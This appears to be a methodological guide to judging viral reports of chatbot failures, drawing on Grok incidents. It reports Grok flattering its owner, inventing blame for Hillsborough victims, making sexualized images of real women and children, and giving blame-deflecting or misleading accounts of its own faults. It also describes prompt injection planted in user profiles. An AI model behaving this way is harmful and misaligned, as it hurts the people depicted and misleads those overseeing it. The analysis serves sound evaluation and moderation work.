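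The best public test is in TechCrunch's *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone, except Shohei Ohtani* (2025), for which a reporter asked Grok a series of similar questions. Grok chose a painting by Musk over one by Monet or van Gogh, and it chose Musk to pitch over three of the best pitchers in baseball. When the reporter asked whether Musk or a given star should bat at a decisive moment, Grok picked Musk over every star except Shohei Ohtani. It also said that the sprinter Noah Lyles would beat Musk in a race and that Beyoncé was the better singer.

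When the reporter asked Grok to choose between the slugger Kyle Schwarber and Musk, it chose Musk. When the choice was between Schwarber and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, it chose Schwarber. Musk's defenders could object that putting a businessman on a list of baseball players is itself a set-up, but both questions were equally silly, so that alone does not explain the result. This comparison is a small version of the removal test, although the article reports only one answer about Zuckerberg.

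Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk's mention radically impacts Grok's answers* describes a similar comparison on a serious subject. When a user credited Bill Gates with the claim that Rome fell mainly because its population collapsed, Grok rejected it as oversimplified. When another user attributed the claim to Musk, Grok largely endorsed it. A single pair of answers could differ by chance, so a developer would need to repeat both versions many times.

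One outside test did repeat a neutral question. The nonprofit CivAI built a demonstration that asks models to choose a favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives, including Musk. In ten runs for The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, Grok 4.1 Fast chose Musk every time. Ten runs is a small sample, but the same calculation as before gives a lower bound of about 74% for the true rate on that question. Nearly every other model, including the older Grok-3, picked Gandhi. The demonstration involved no hostile thread or goading, so Grok 4.1 Fast's preference for Musk did not depend on either.

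The praise therefore belongs in the plain-request class, and Musk's explanation does not fit the evidence well, though it fits some of the later posts better. PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* recounts that once people saw the pattern, they began asking how Musk compared with others at obscene and disgusting activities, and Grok again declared him the winner. These users were plainly baiting Grok, but the fault they had found was already there, and the mildest questions give the best evidence of it.

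The cause of the praise is less clear than its class. Engadget observed that the praise roughly coincided with the release of Grok 4.1 a few days earlier. According to The Decoder's summary of xAI's safety report, sycophancy rose from 0.07 in Grok 4 to 0.19 and 0.23 in the two versions of Grok 4.1. But that score measures agreement with users who are clearly wrong, and TechCrunch pointed out that a generally sycophantic model would flatter everyone. Grok 4's public system prompt did not name Musk, but it included a note that Grok tended to repeat its creators' public remarks when users asked for its own opinion, and that the underlying model would be fixed.

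PC Gamer thought it extremely likely that Musk had made Grok more flattering on purpose, but offered no direct evidence. Some evidence suggests that changes by Musk and xAI have affected Grok's other answers. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that The New York Times analysed thousands of Grok's responses and found that they shifted with Musk's interventions. That could make a deliberate change more plausible here, but it doesn't show that one happened.

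xAI deleted many of the posts, including replies to TechCrunch's reporter. Deletion limits the spread of a bad answer, but it also takes away the evidence that outsiders would need to check the company's explanation. A developer can avoid this by archiving each post, with its full context, before removing it.

### Requests for vulgarity, March 2026

In early March 2026, users of X began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments with nothing held back. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) reports that Grok replied with racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. It also blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 of them, although inquests found in 2016 that the victims were unlawfully killed. When a Celtic-branded account asked for vulgarity about Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow rivals, Grok blamed the club for the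 1971 disaster at its own ground.

The users made these requests deliberately. Sports Illustrated's *'Sickening, Irresponsible'—Man Utd, Liverpool Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle* describes anonymous users who explicitly aimed to offend fans. In *Hillsborough survivors 'appalled' by Grok AI posts*, Humphries and Gaier report that the account that made the Hillsborough request had posted or shared a stream of racist, antisemitic and far-right content. Charlotte Hennessy, whose father died in the disaster, said the user had targeted families before.

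Even so, the requests were plain. The user asked for a vulgar post about Liverpool that mentioned Hillsborough and the Heysel disaster, and Grok wrote it. But the request, as Humphries and Gaier describe it, did not ask for a false account of who caused the disasters. Grok seems to have added the accusation against the supporters itself.

A developer can separate these problems by asking Grok a neutral question about what caused the Hillsborough disaster. If Grok answers correctly, its knowledge is sound and the fault is limited to what it will write when someone asks for abuse. If it blames the supporters even then, the fault is much wider, and the vulgar requests only revealed it.

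Replaying the requests with different wording would also help test any repair. Harris noticed that some requests for "vulgar" comments got no reply, possibly because someone had programmed Grok not to respond to certain terms. If only that word is blocked, asking for something crude or merciless may still produce the same abuse.

### Accusations planted in profiles, August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Grok posted a call for Elon Musk's assassination and a baseless accusation that he viewed child sexual abuse material. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026), users had apparently put the statements in their profiles and manipulated Grok into repeating them.

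This resembled the "repeat after me" trick that users played on Tay ten years earlier. Users supplied the words in both cases, but here the words were in the profile rather than the request, so someone reading only the thread could have thought Grok wrote them. This makes it a case of planted context. Staff have to recover the profile as it was when Grok replied, because the user can rewrite it a minute later.

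The trick exploits a general weakness of language models. They cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from text written by an untrusted stranger, as *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, an August 2026 article about a different attack, explains. Putting instructions in such text to control a model is called prompt injection. If replays confirmed this cause, training Grok to speak better of Musk would not fix the problem, because users could plant an accusation against anyone else. The faults to correct would be how Grok treats profile text and its willingness to post a serious accusation without support.

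When users asked Grok to explain the posts, it attributed them to prompt injection. It also called the accusation a system error with no evidence behind it, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). IBTimes UK put this explanation in a headline. The explanation matches what reporters found, but Grok's statement adds almost nothing to the evidence. The model generates an explanation like any other reply, from a thread that may include the user's accusation and other people's theories, not from a record of what produced the earlier answer.

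A chatbot's explanations can also deflect blame or play down a problem. After the football posts, Grok replied to complaints that it followed prompts "without added censorship" and that there had been "No initiation of harm on my end." During the August nonsense, its account on X said the glitch was rare and temporary while some users were still getting nonsense after several refreshes. Staff can use such an explanation to choose what to remove from the context first, but only the replays can show whether it is right. Staff can also post from a chatbot's account, as they apparently did with the July 2025 statement about ablations, so it helps to know who wrote an explanation and what tests they ran.

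### Whether provocation excuses the answer

Developers sometimes argue that a bad output is not a real failure because users provoked it. xAI came close to this argument in July 2026, when it sued a user it accused of creating child sexual abuse material with Grok. Novak (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* that the lawsuit called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

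The argument is right that the user is responsible. Hennessy made the same point about the Hillsborough post, urging people to remember "an actual human behind that request". But the chatbot may still have been wrong to comply. Provocation explains why the output appeared when and where it did. If the developer would want a different answer to the same request, compliance is a fault, no matter who asked or why. Musk accepted this in July 2025. PolitiFact reports that he explained Grok's antisemitic posts by calling it "too compliant to user prompts" and said that xAI was addressing the problem.

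The excuse is even weaker for a platform chatbot, because the people hurt by its posts are often not the ones who prompted it. The Hillsborough post gave the user what he had asked for, but the bereaved families had to read it.

PC Gamer mocked Musk's explanation by comparing it to calling an exploding microwave "self-destructive usage". The comparison is fair for people who asked a simple question about quarterbacks, but less so for those who asked for something obscene and got it, since they were trying to get bad output.

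Developers can reasonably reply that a determined user can get something bad out of almost any model. Models learn from rough writing as well as careful writing, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* suggests that a model may mirror the rough writing when users push it to. Someone who shares only the worst of many attempts can make a fairly reliable chatbot look terrible. A baited output proves that the model can fail under the conditions that produced it, but by itself it is weak evidence of how the model responds to ordinary questions.

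This reply limits what a developer can infer from a baited output, but it does not make every such output harmless. The effort required also matters. Any user can get an answer that takes one open request, as with the football posts, but not every user can get one that takes hundreds of attempts and a carefully prepared context. Severity matters too, because a developer may reasonably tolerate an occasional rude joke but not a call for someone's murder, however hard a user worked to get it.

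In the worked example, Wren failed 60% of the time on one loaded request from an account with a planted profile. Even the neutral result covers only a question that staff chose. Neither figure shows how often people who use Wren for their own purposes encounter the fault, since that depends on what they ask and how often.

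## Estimating how often the failure occurs in ordinary use

Prevalence is the share of a chatbot's outputs, in a stated kind of use, that show a given fault. Replay tests cannot measure it. Viral screenshots cannot either, even if all of them are genuine, because people shared them for being bad and nobody counted the acceptable answers. A collection of 300 real failures could come from a chatbot that fails once in ten thousand replies or once in three.

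### A worked example of distorted reports

Suppose Wren posts a million replies in a month, 1,000 of them to people baiting it. Suppose also that one in every 1,000 views of a failed answer leads to a report, and that nobody files false reports. The formula for the number of reports, *R = N × p × v × r + F*, then gives very different results for the replies to baiters and for the rest.

| | Ordinary replies | Baited replies |
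|---|---|---|
| Replies (*N*) | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate (*p*) | 1 in 10,000 | 30% |
| Failures (*N × p*) | About 100 | 300 |
| Average views per failure (*v*) | 20 | 50,000 |
| Reports, at 1 per 1,000 views | About 2 | 15,000 |

Baited replies make up a thousandth of all replies but produce nearly all the reports. If Wren became ten times worse in ordinary use, failing once in 1,000 replies, monthly reports would rise from about 15,002 to 15,020, which is too small a change to notice. If the baiters lost interest instead, reports would fall to about two, and a developer who had just edited the system prompt might believe the edit had worked.

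Even if the baited failures were less popular, averaging 500 views each, they would still produce 150 reports, compared with two from the ordinary failures.

The developer also needs to distinguish the failure rate per output, which describes how the chatbot behaves, from the rate per view, which describes what its audience saw. In the example, 400 of the million replies failed, or 0.04%. But if every reply except the baited failures averaged 20 views, about 43% of all views were of a failed answer. A developer who looks only at the rate per output will underestimate the public's exposure. Looking only at the rate per view may lead the developer to retrain the model for everybody because of 300 replies, when limiting their spread would have done more.

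### Drawing a sample

To estimate the failure rate per reply, staff draw replies at random from the server logs and reviewers check them. Every reply has the same chance of selection, however many people saw it or complained about it. To estimate the rate per view, staff draw views at random instead, so a reply with 50,000 views is 2,500 times as likely to be selected as one with 20.

Staff have to decide which requests count as ordinary before anyone reads the replies. If they class a request as baiting because the answer was bad, the failure rate in ordinary use will be zero by definition. Rudeness is also a poor test, since many people who are rude to a chatbot sincerely want an answer. Sorting mistakes matter because baiting so often produces failures. A random sample of 3,000 of Wren's replies would contain about three baited ones, and these would account for more failures on average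 than all the others together.

As with replays, reviewers who find no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen replies can put the true rate below about 1 in 1,000. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, Wren's rate in ordinary use, they would need about 30,000 replies without a failure. Reading those at half a minute each would take 250 hours and give only an upper limit. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20% either way, reviewers would need to find roughly 100 failures, which means reading about a million replies.

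A plain random sample also gives little information about rare subjects. If 1% of Wren's replies concern cycling law, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Staff can draw 3,000 replies on cycling law and 3,000 on everything else, but then they must weight the results by each group's share of all replies. Suppose they find 30 failures in the cycling sample (1%) and three in the other (0.1%). Pooling the samples gives 33 failures in 6,000 replies, or 0.55%. Weighting them gives 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.11%, so the pooled figure is about five times the correct rate.

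Uneven sampling can also give a bad period too little weight. Migliarini and colleagues found toxic language in 0.09% of the Grok replies they collected between March and October 2025. In most months they took up to 300 conversations from every six-hour block, but in July they took about 150 while adjusting their software. A simple percentage of all the replies collected therefore underweights July, the month of the MechaHitler posts. They already treat the figure as a conservative lower bound because X may have deleted some posts.

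### What a sample of Grok's replies shows

Outsiders can sample Grok's public posts, though not xAI's logs. For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei and colleagues collected 41,735 interactions in English between 15 August and 17 November 2025. X limited them to 500 a day, which they spread across the hours of the day in proportion to Grok's traffic the week before, taking 28 from the busiest hour and 16 from the quietest. For each reply, they also retrieved the request, the post it answered and the post that began the thread.

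Mei and colleagues counted traffic separately. The week of 7.1 million requests was unusually busy. Over the three months, requests averaged about 23,000 an hour, or 3.9 million a week, and Grok answered more than two million of them each week. The late-August peak followed a promotional video with more than 78 million views, though the researchers could not be certain that the video caused it.

The median Grok reply had 20 views, while the median post that began a thread had 39,304. Users typically called on Grok about eight hours after the thread began, when most of the audience had probably left, and they had fewer followers than the people who started the threads. Bobek and colleagues, sampling from March to May 2025, found a similarly small median of 44 views. The average in the later sample was 147 views. Using that average in the worked example would give about 15 reports from ordinary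 failures instead of two, which is still only a thousandth of the total.

Users debated with Grok in 13.5% of interactions and wanted it to support their side of an argument in 18.9%, though one interaction could fall into several categories. Bobek and colleagues, who gave each request a single label, classed 12.5% as debate and 0.4% as harassment. Much of Grok's ordinary use is therefore argumentative, and a developer who dismissed every combative thread as an attack would discard many sincere interactions.

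The view counts leave out some replies. When Mei and colleagues checked again after 48 hours, 15% of the replies were gone, usually along with the request. The missing replies may differ from the rest, because users may be more likely to delete a request if they regret it or don't want others to see the answer.

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the categories. On 100 interactions that two of the researchers had labelled, its agreement with them was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.60 before they revised the model's instructions, apparently on the same interactions, so it might be slightly lower on new ones. The model sometimes misclassified debates with Grok as requests for information, which suggests the real share of debates is higher than measured.

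The study has no category for baiting, so someone trying to get an embarrassing answer might appear under debate, creative requests or questions about Grok itself, alongside many people with no such aim. Mei and colleagues also did not count how many answers were wrong or offensive. Their study gives good estimates of how often people call on Grok and how few people see a typical reply, but not of the failure rate or the share of requests meant to produce failures.

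### How early votes sway later ones

A large number of ratings does not make up for the lack of a random sample when people can see how others have voted, because the ratings are then not independent. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested this in a five-month experiment with 101,281 comments on a news site where users vote on comments. They raised or lowered the scores of randomly chosen comments and observed what later readers did.

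According to MIT News, the next reader was 32% more likely to vote for a comment with a falsely raised score than for an untouched one. By the end, the average rating of these comments was 25% higher. Falsely lowered scores attracted more negative votes, but even more readers voted positively, apparently to correct an unfair score. Falsely raised scores had a positive effect on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news.

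A later experiment on Reddit had a less reassuring result for developers worried about organized downvoting. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, randomly gave each of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote, and checked the scores four days later. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an upvote had no clear effect on the average final score, but a downvote lowered it by 37%.

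The sites work differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Reddit places higher-scoring comments nearer the top, so a downvote also reduces how many people see a comment. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) uses a statistical model to separate the influence of an answer's position from that of earlier votes. In a politics community, the estimated chance of a positive vote fell as an answer moved down the page. At any given position, it was higher if earlier votes had been mostly positive. These estimates come from past votes, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the experiments.

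Hostile comments may also increase a post's reach. In a Facebook experiment, *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) compared adverts on a divisive issue with supportive or opposing comments from real users. Those with opposing comments drew significantly more interactions and clicks. If the same is true of chatbot replies, hostile comments beneath one of Wren's answers could bring it more readers, some of whom would then complain.

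None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so their percentages should not go into the formula. The experiments do show why 15,000 reports are not 15,000 independent judgements, even when every report comes from a real person who did not coordinate with the others.

Votes, views and complaints can sway reviewers too, so staff should use blind labelling, in which reviewers see only the reply and the context they need to judge it. Staff can mix reported replies with randomly drawn ones so that reviewers do not know which is which, but only the random ones count towards prevalence.

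### When the volume was real

In the winter of 2025–26, the many complaints about Grok reflected many harmful outputs. Starting in late December, X users asked it to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually, and Grok posted the results. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

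Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, checked a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's totals. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers the start of the surge. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

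| Estimate by | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% of images, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% of images, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
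| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different kinds of images and different periods. For example, the Center's definition included people in swimwear, while Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed to be conservative. The Center checked 20,000 images, so chance alone would move its 65% figure by less than one percentage point. The three estimates that give totals or hourly rates work out to roughly 200,000, 270,000 and 160,000 images a day. These figures are close for such different methods, and they show that the problem was very large.

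Most of the users seem to have wanted the pictures themselves, and the people in the photographs were real whatever the users' motives. A developer that assumed the complaints were a campaign would have been badly wrong. Prevalence can also change quickly. Image traffic rose fourteenfold within days, so xAI could have learned almost nothing about the first week of January from a sample taken in mid-December. A developer has to measure again when a trick spreads widely enough to become ordinary use.

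The estimate also has to be repeated after a correction. On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to users who paid for certain features. The following week X said that nobody could ask the account for images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. However, Conger and colleagues noticed that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

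For a later, larger study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 by opening its replies page at random times. They could analyse 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. The share falls to 2.94% if 57 requests from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture are left out. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits and once passed 6%, so Grok was still producing these images weeks after the restrictions.

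The 65% and 3% figures are not evidence that the problem shrank, because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with an explicit request and a real person, while the Center counted any sexualized image. The percentage also depends on the denominator, since 1,526 cases are 3% of the image conversations but less than 0.1% of everything the researchers collected.

Fontana and colleagues checked whole conversations, which is a good way to find this failure because users often reached a sexual image through a series of small edits, such as opening a button or making a fabric more transparent. A reviewer who saw only the last request might have found it harmless.

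Reading 50,000 conversations by hand would have taken too long, so a model screened them first. It flagged 2,643, and a human reviewer confirmed 58% of those as failures. Fontana and colleagues had a good reason for using a single reviewer, which was to limit how many people had to look at disturbing images. But the count therefore depends on one person's judgement, and three of the researchers had sometimes disagreed in an earlier check of 200 conversations.

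The same check included 100 conversations that the model had not flagged, and the published figures suggest that it should have flagged about one of them. The model left about 47,400 conversations unflagged, so a miss rate of 1% would add about 470 cases and raise the estimate from 3% to 4%. Fontana and colleagues conclude that missed cases are probably few, but one miss in a sample of 100 is too little evidence to tell whether the true number is close to zero or in the thousands. Staff who screen with a model should therefore check a much larger sample of the conversations it doesn't flag.

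Missing images also make the rate uncertain. The researchers could not retrieve the images in another 1,436 conversations, possibly because X had removed them. If all of those conversations were cases, the rate would be 5.8%.

Nine people also accounted for a fifth of the cases, and 170 repeat requesters for more than half. Suspending those nine accounts might have lowered the measured rate without making Grok any more likely to refuse the next person who asked. Staff should count how many users encounter a fault as well as how many outputs show it. They should also be cautious about their margins of error when a few people account for many of the failures, because the usual formulas assume that replies are independent.

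### Severe harm that is rare

One objection to relying on prevalence is that some harms demand action however rare they are. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample of 20,000, or about 0.5%. From this it estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 such images in 11 days. Allowing for sampling error, the number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, but even the low end would not justify leaving the feature as it was.

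The objection is right, and for harm of this kind a single confirmed case is reason enough to act. The developer should not wait for an estimate of prevalence before acting, but still needs one to know how much material to look for and whether the correction has worked. For less serious faults, the decision to act or wait depends more on how common they are.

Random samples are also likely to miss very rare faults. If a fault appears in one reply in ten million, a sample of 30,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including it. But Grok posts more than two million replies a week at the average rate Mei and colleagues observed, so such a fault would appear about once a month. The developer would most likely learn of it from a complaint, possibly by someone who had been trying to provoke it.

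## Judging whether a wave of reports is organized

Complaints can reveal faults that samples miss, but 4,000 complaints may come from 4,000 people who each noticed something wrong, or from an organized group on one forum. Usually only the platform can see who reported what, so outside researchers have mostly studied the public comments of organized crowds.

### Conflicts and raids between communities

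Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, examined 40 months of activity in 36,000 Reddit communities. They collected 137,113 cases in which a post in one community linked to a post in another, and asked whether the link had sent people across to comment. Because some people move between communities anyway, the researchers paired each linked post with one from the same community and about the same time that had not been linked to. In the 12 hours after the link appeared, members of the linking community made 8.8 times as many comments on the linked post as in the 12 hours before, compared with 1.6 times as many on the comparison posts.

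Kumar and colleagues counted any rise above 1.6-fold as a mobilization, which gave 22,075 cases. A program trained on crowdworkers' labels judged that hostile posts had started 1,809 of these. Under 1% of communities started 74% of those 1,809 conflicts. The counts are rough, because a rise from one comment to two would qualify, and the program was right about hostility only 80% of the time in tests. Some concentration was also inevitable, since with 1,809 conflicts among 36,000 communities, about 95% of communities would have started none even if no community had started more than one. Still, the busiest communities averaged more than three each, so a developer has reason to record where earlier waves came from.

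Very active members tended to start these conflicts, while much less active members carried them out. A developer who looks only at the accounts that filed complaints may therefore find little to connect them with the organizers. The developer may also be seeing only one side of a conflict, since *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) found that 77.2% of conflicts ran in both directions.

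Raids from 4chan's politics board, where users shared instructions for baiting Tay, are harder to trace because 4chan has no accounts. Openly calling for a raid could also get a user banned, so some posted a link to a target with only the words "you know what to do". Hine and colleagues (2016), in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, looked for raids by comparing when people posted on the board and on YouTube. They studied 19,568 YouTube videos that users had linked to in 10,809 threads on the board. For each video, they shifted the times of the YouTube comments relative to the times of the thread's posts until the two series matched best. If the same people are writing in both places, the best match needs almost no shift.

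The more hateful comments a video received while its thread was active, the more closely the timing of its comments matched the timing of posts in the thread. The closely synchronized videos also tended to share commenters with other videos, which suggests that the same accounts were raiding repeatedly. For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while the thread was active, but a video in the news could cause a peak in both places without a raid. Hine and colleagues were confident that raids were happening but did not claim they could classify individual cases.

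They also followed a campaign against an automated system, Google's new anti-trolling software. In September 2016 a thread proposed confusing the software by replacing racial slurs with company names. Use of the word "google" on the board rose to more than five times its normal rate. In a sample of Twitter posts, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of 3 million tweets on its busiest day, far less than the press coverage suggested. So a developer who finds a call to action knows what someone wanted to happen, but still has to count the people who responded.

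Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018), in *You Know What to Do*, tried to use a video's title, description, thumbnail and speech to predict whether it would be raided. They used 428 raided videos, 789 that 4chan users had linked to but not raided, and 14,444 others from YouTube. Given a random raided video and a random other one, their system scored the raided one higher 94% of the time. But only 85 of the almost 15,000 videos in the test set had been raided. The system caught about 75 of those, and it also flagged more than 2,000 videos that nobody had raided. On the harder task of picking out raided videos among those linked from 4chan, about a third of the videos it flagged had been raided. If organized waves of complaints were rare, a detector for them would likewise flag mostly ordinary waves.

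A later system, *TUBERAIDER* (Saeed, Papadamou and colleagues, 2023), tries to identify the community behind a raid. It looks for a peak in a video's comments, then compares the commenters' vocabulary with the slang of three communities. Vocabulary alone identified the right source for 790 of 2,242 videos, hardly better than guessing among the three. The finished system also used timing and was right more than 75% of the time. "Right" here means the community where the link had appeared, which does not prove that its members attacked. A developer who penalized the community it identified could punish the wrong people in up to a quarter of cases.

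### Networks that file false reports

The best evidence on mass reporting comes from Meta, which can see the complaints filed on Facebook and Instagram. In *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*, Gleicher (2021) described a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other government critics. Its members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets, mainly through authentic accounts and duplicates of them. Earlier that year, according to BusinessWorld, Meta had removed a Vietnamese group called E47 that mobilized members to report posts they disliked. Gleicher also described a brigading network in Italy and France, linked to an anti-vaccination movement, that flooded the posts of doctors, journalists and politicians with comments.

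Other networks worked harder to make false complaints look true. Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues (2022) reported in *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* that Meta had removed about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages in Indonesia. Some members created fake accounts in the names of real people, then used them to report the real people for impersonation. They also replaced letters with numbers when discussing their targets, to avoid detection. Nimmo and Gleicher (2023) reported in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* that a network linked to the Bolivian government combined mass reporting with fake accounts and its own "news media" brands.

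According to *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), some analysts call mass reporting "DDoS 2.0", after attacks that overload a server with requests. False complaints can fill a chatbot's complaint queue in the same way.

Meta's reports show that such networks exist and how they work. They are weaker evidence of how common the networks are, because they cover only those Meta found and chose to describe. Nimmo and colleagues say that staff investigate these networks by hand and limit each removal carefully, to avoid silencing innocent users.

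### Signs of coordination

A developer usually has the time and text of each complaint, the account that sent it, and sometimes the page the sender came from. Staff can start by counting complaints about one kind of prompt each hour and comparing the count with the same hour in earlier weeks. Then they divide the complaints by the number of views. Suppose Wren usually gets five complaints an hour about cycling and suddenly gets 250. If views of those answers have also risen fiftyfold, readers are complaining at their usual rate and amplification explains the burst. If views have only doubled, the rate per view is 25 times higher, and either the answer is much worse than usual or someone is sending people to the form. When staff know of a forum thread about the answer, they can compare the timing of its posts with the timing of the complaints, as Hine and colleagues did with YouTube comments.

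To compare the wording of two complaints, staff can break each into overlapping sequences of three words, then divide the number of sequences they share by the number of different sequences in the pair. If each complaint has 30 sequences and they share 24, the score is 24/36, or about 67%. Two people writing independently would rarely score that high once staff have removed quotations from Wren's answer and any text the form supplied.

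This method is getting easier to evade, because a language model can write the same complaint in thousands of ways. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes AI-generated content as nearly standard in many of the threats the company tracks. Meta says its detection relies on behaviour and technical traces, which do not depend on how convincing the text is. However, Meta is assessing its own defences, and its claim concerns scams and influence campaigns more than complaints. Staff can also compare what the complaints allege, since a hundred rewritten versions may all keep the same wrong date or cropped screenshot. Smooth prose alone is weak evidence of organization, because honest people also use language models to write complaints.

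A shared referral link is more direct evidence. When someone follows a link to the complaint form, the browser may send the address of the page the link was on, and the link itself can carry its own code. If 3,600 of 4,000 complaints came through the link pinned in the motorists' forum, staff know how those people reached the form, but not whether they had seen Wren's answer. An organizer can avoid leaving this trace by asking members to type in the address.

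Account age can be a misleading sign. Meta disabled about 575,000 accounts created in bulk, mostly in Pakistan, and believes someone was storing them so that they would look old when used. They had hardly any activity, so there was little data for the usual behavioural checks, but many of their Hindi names were unpronounceable strings of letters. The Vietnamese network presents the opposite difficulty, since most of its accounts belonged to real people. A new account can also be honest, since a bereaved relative may join the platform only to complain about a post.

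A few fake accounts in a wave don't prove much either. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users in the last quarter of 2025, so a similar share among complainants would not be unusual. Finding many accounts run from a few devices is stronger evidence of organization, although families and libraries also share devices. Meta found this pattern in a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages behind a gift-card fraud.

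Shared devices suggest sock puppets, which the developer can count as one complainant. Shared wording or a shared link could come from thousands of real people who agree with one another. Staff should record which kind of evidence they found, because both may be labeled "coordinated".

### How much overlap is suspicious

Accounts that repeatedly report the same posts may be working together. Staff can judge whether an overlap is surprising by comparing it with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose users have reported 10,000 different posts, and two accounts have each reported 20 of them. If both accounts chose at random, each post the first account reported would have a 20 in 10,000 chance of being among those the second reported. The expected overlap would be 20 × 20/10,000, or 0.04 posts, so chance would not plausibly explain an overlap of 15.

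Smaller overlaps need more care when there are many accounts. Four thousand accounts form about eight million pairs. If each account reported 20 of the 10,000 posts at random, about 5,600 pairs would share at least two posts, and fewer than one pair, on average, would share four or more. Staff who flagged every pair that shared two posts would accuse thousands of people because of coincidence.

But people do not choose which posts to report at random. Two cyclists who have never met will both read posts about cycling and object to similar ones. The same overlap of 15 is much more likely to occur by chance if the accounts were choosing from a smaller set of posts.

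| Posts the two accounts were choosing from | Expected overlap | Chance of sharing 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 reported posts | 0.04 | Practically zero |
| 100 reported posts about cycling | 4 | Less than one in a billion |
| 30 cycling posts that spread widely that month | 13.3 | About one in six |

Staff rarely know the right set, so they should measure how many reports similar users share. They can use accounts that follow the same people, read the same subjects and report about as often, but have no known tie to the forum. An overlap of 15 reports is ordinary if pairs of these accounts typically share 12 to 16, but not if they typically share two.

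The choice of comparison users can reveal a campaign or hide it. If half of them belong to the forum without the developer knowing, the campaign raises the baseline and its own members look normal. If the comparison users have no interest in cycling, every keen cyclist looks like part of a campaign. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing each comparison post from the same community at nearly the same time. A developer can also check how much the same accounts overlapped in the months before the forum's members took an interest in Wren.

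Even comparing two accounts against a well-chosen baseline only shows that they are linked more closely than the accounts of similar people usually are. Their owners could be friends who send each other posts.

### What a report can express

A report usually contains little information, whoever sends it. In *What is a flag for?*, Crawford and Gillespie (2014) call the flag "a thin form of communication". On the video service Vine it was a single click, with no way to say which rule the video broke or how serious the problem was. Other sites offered menus, but the choices reflected the site's own categories. None let a user say that something was troubling but should stay up. People also flag things for reasons other than offence, which a click does not record.

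Crawford and Gillespie's main example is a picture of two men kissing, from the British soap opera *EastEnders*. Facebook removed it after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content, then restored it and apologized after a public outcry. Crawford and Gillespie do not say that these users had organized, and a few people acting separately can be just as wrong as a campaign.

A better form can help a chatbot's developer with both problems. It can include fields for a link to the answer, what was wrong with it, what a correct answer would have been, and whether the person saw the chatbot's answer in the thread or in a screenshot. Staff can check these details, and a campaigner who never saw the answer will find them harder to supply. But each extra question discourages sincere people, especially those who are upset or writing in a second language.

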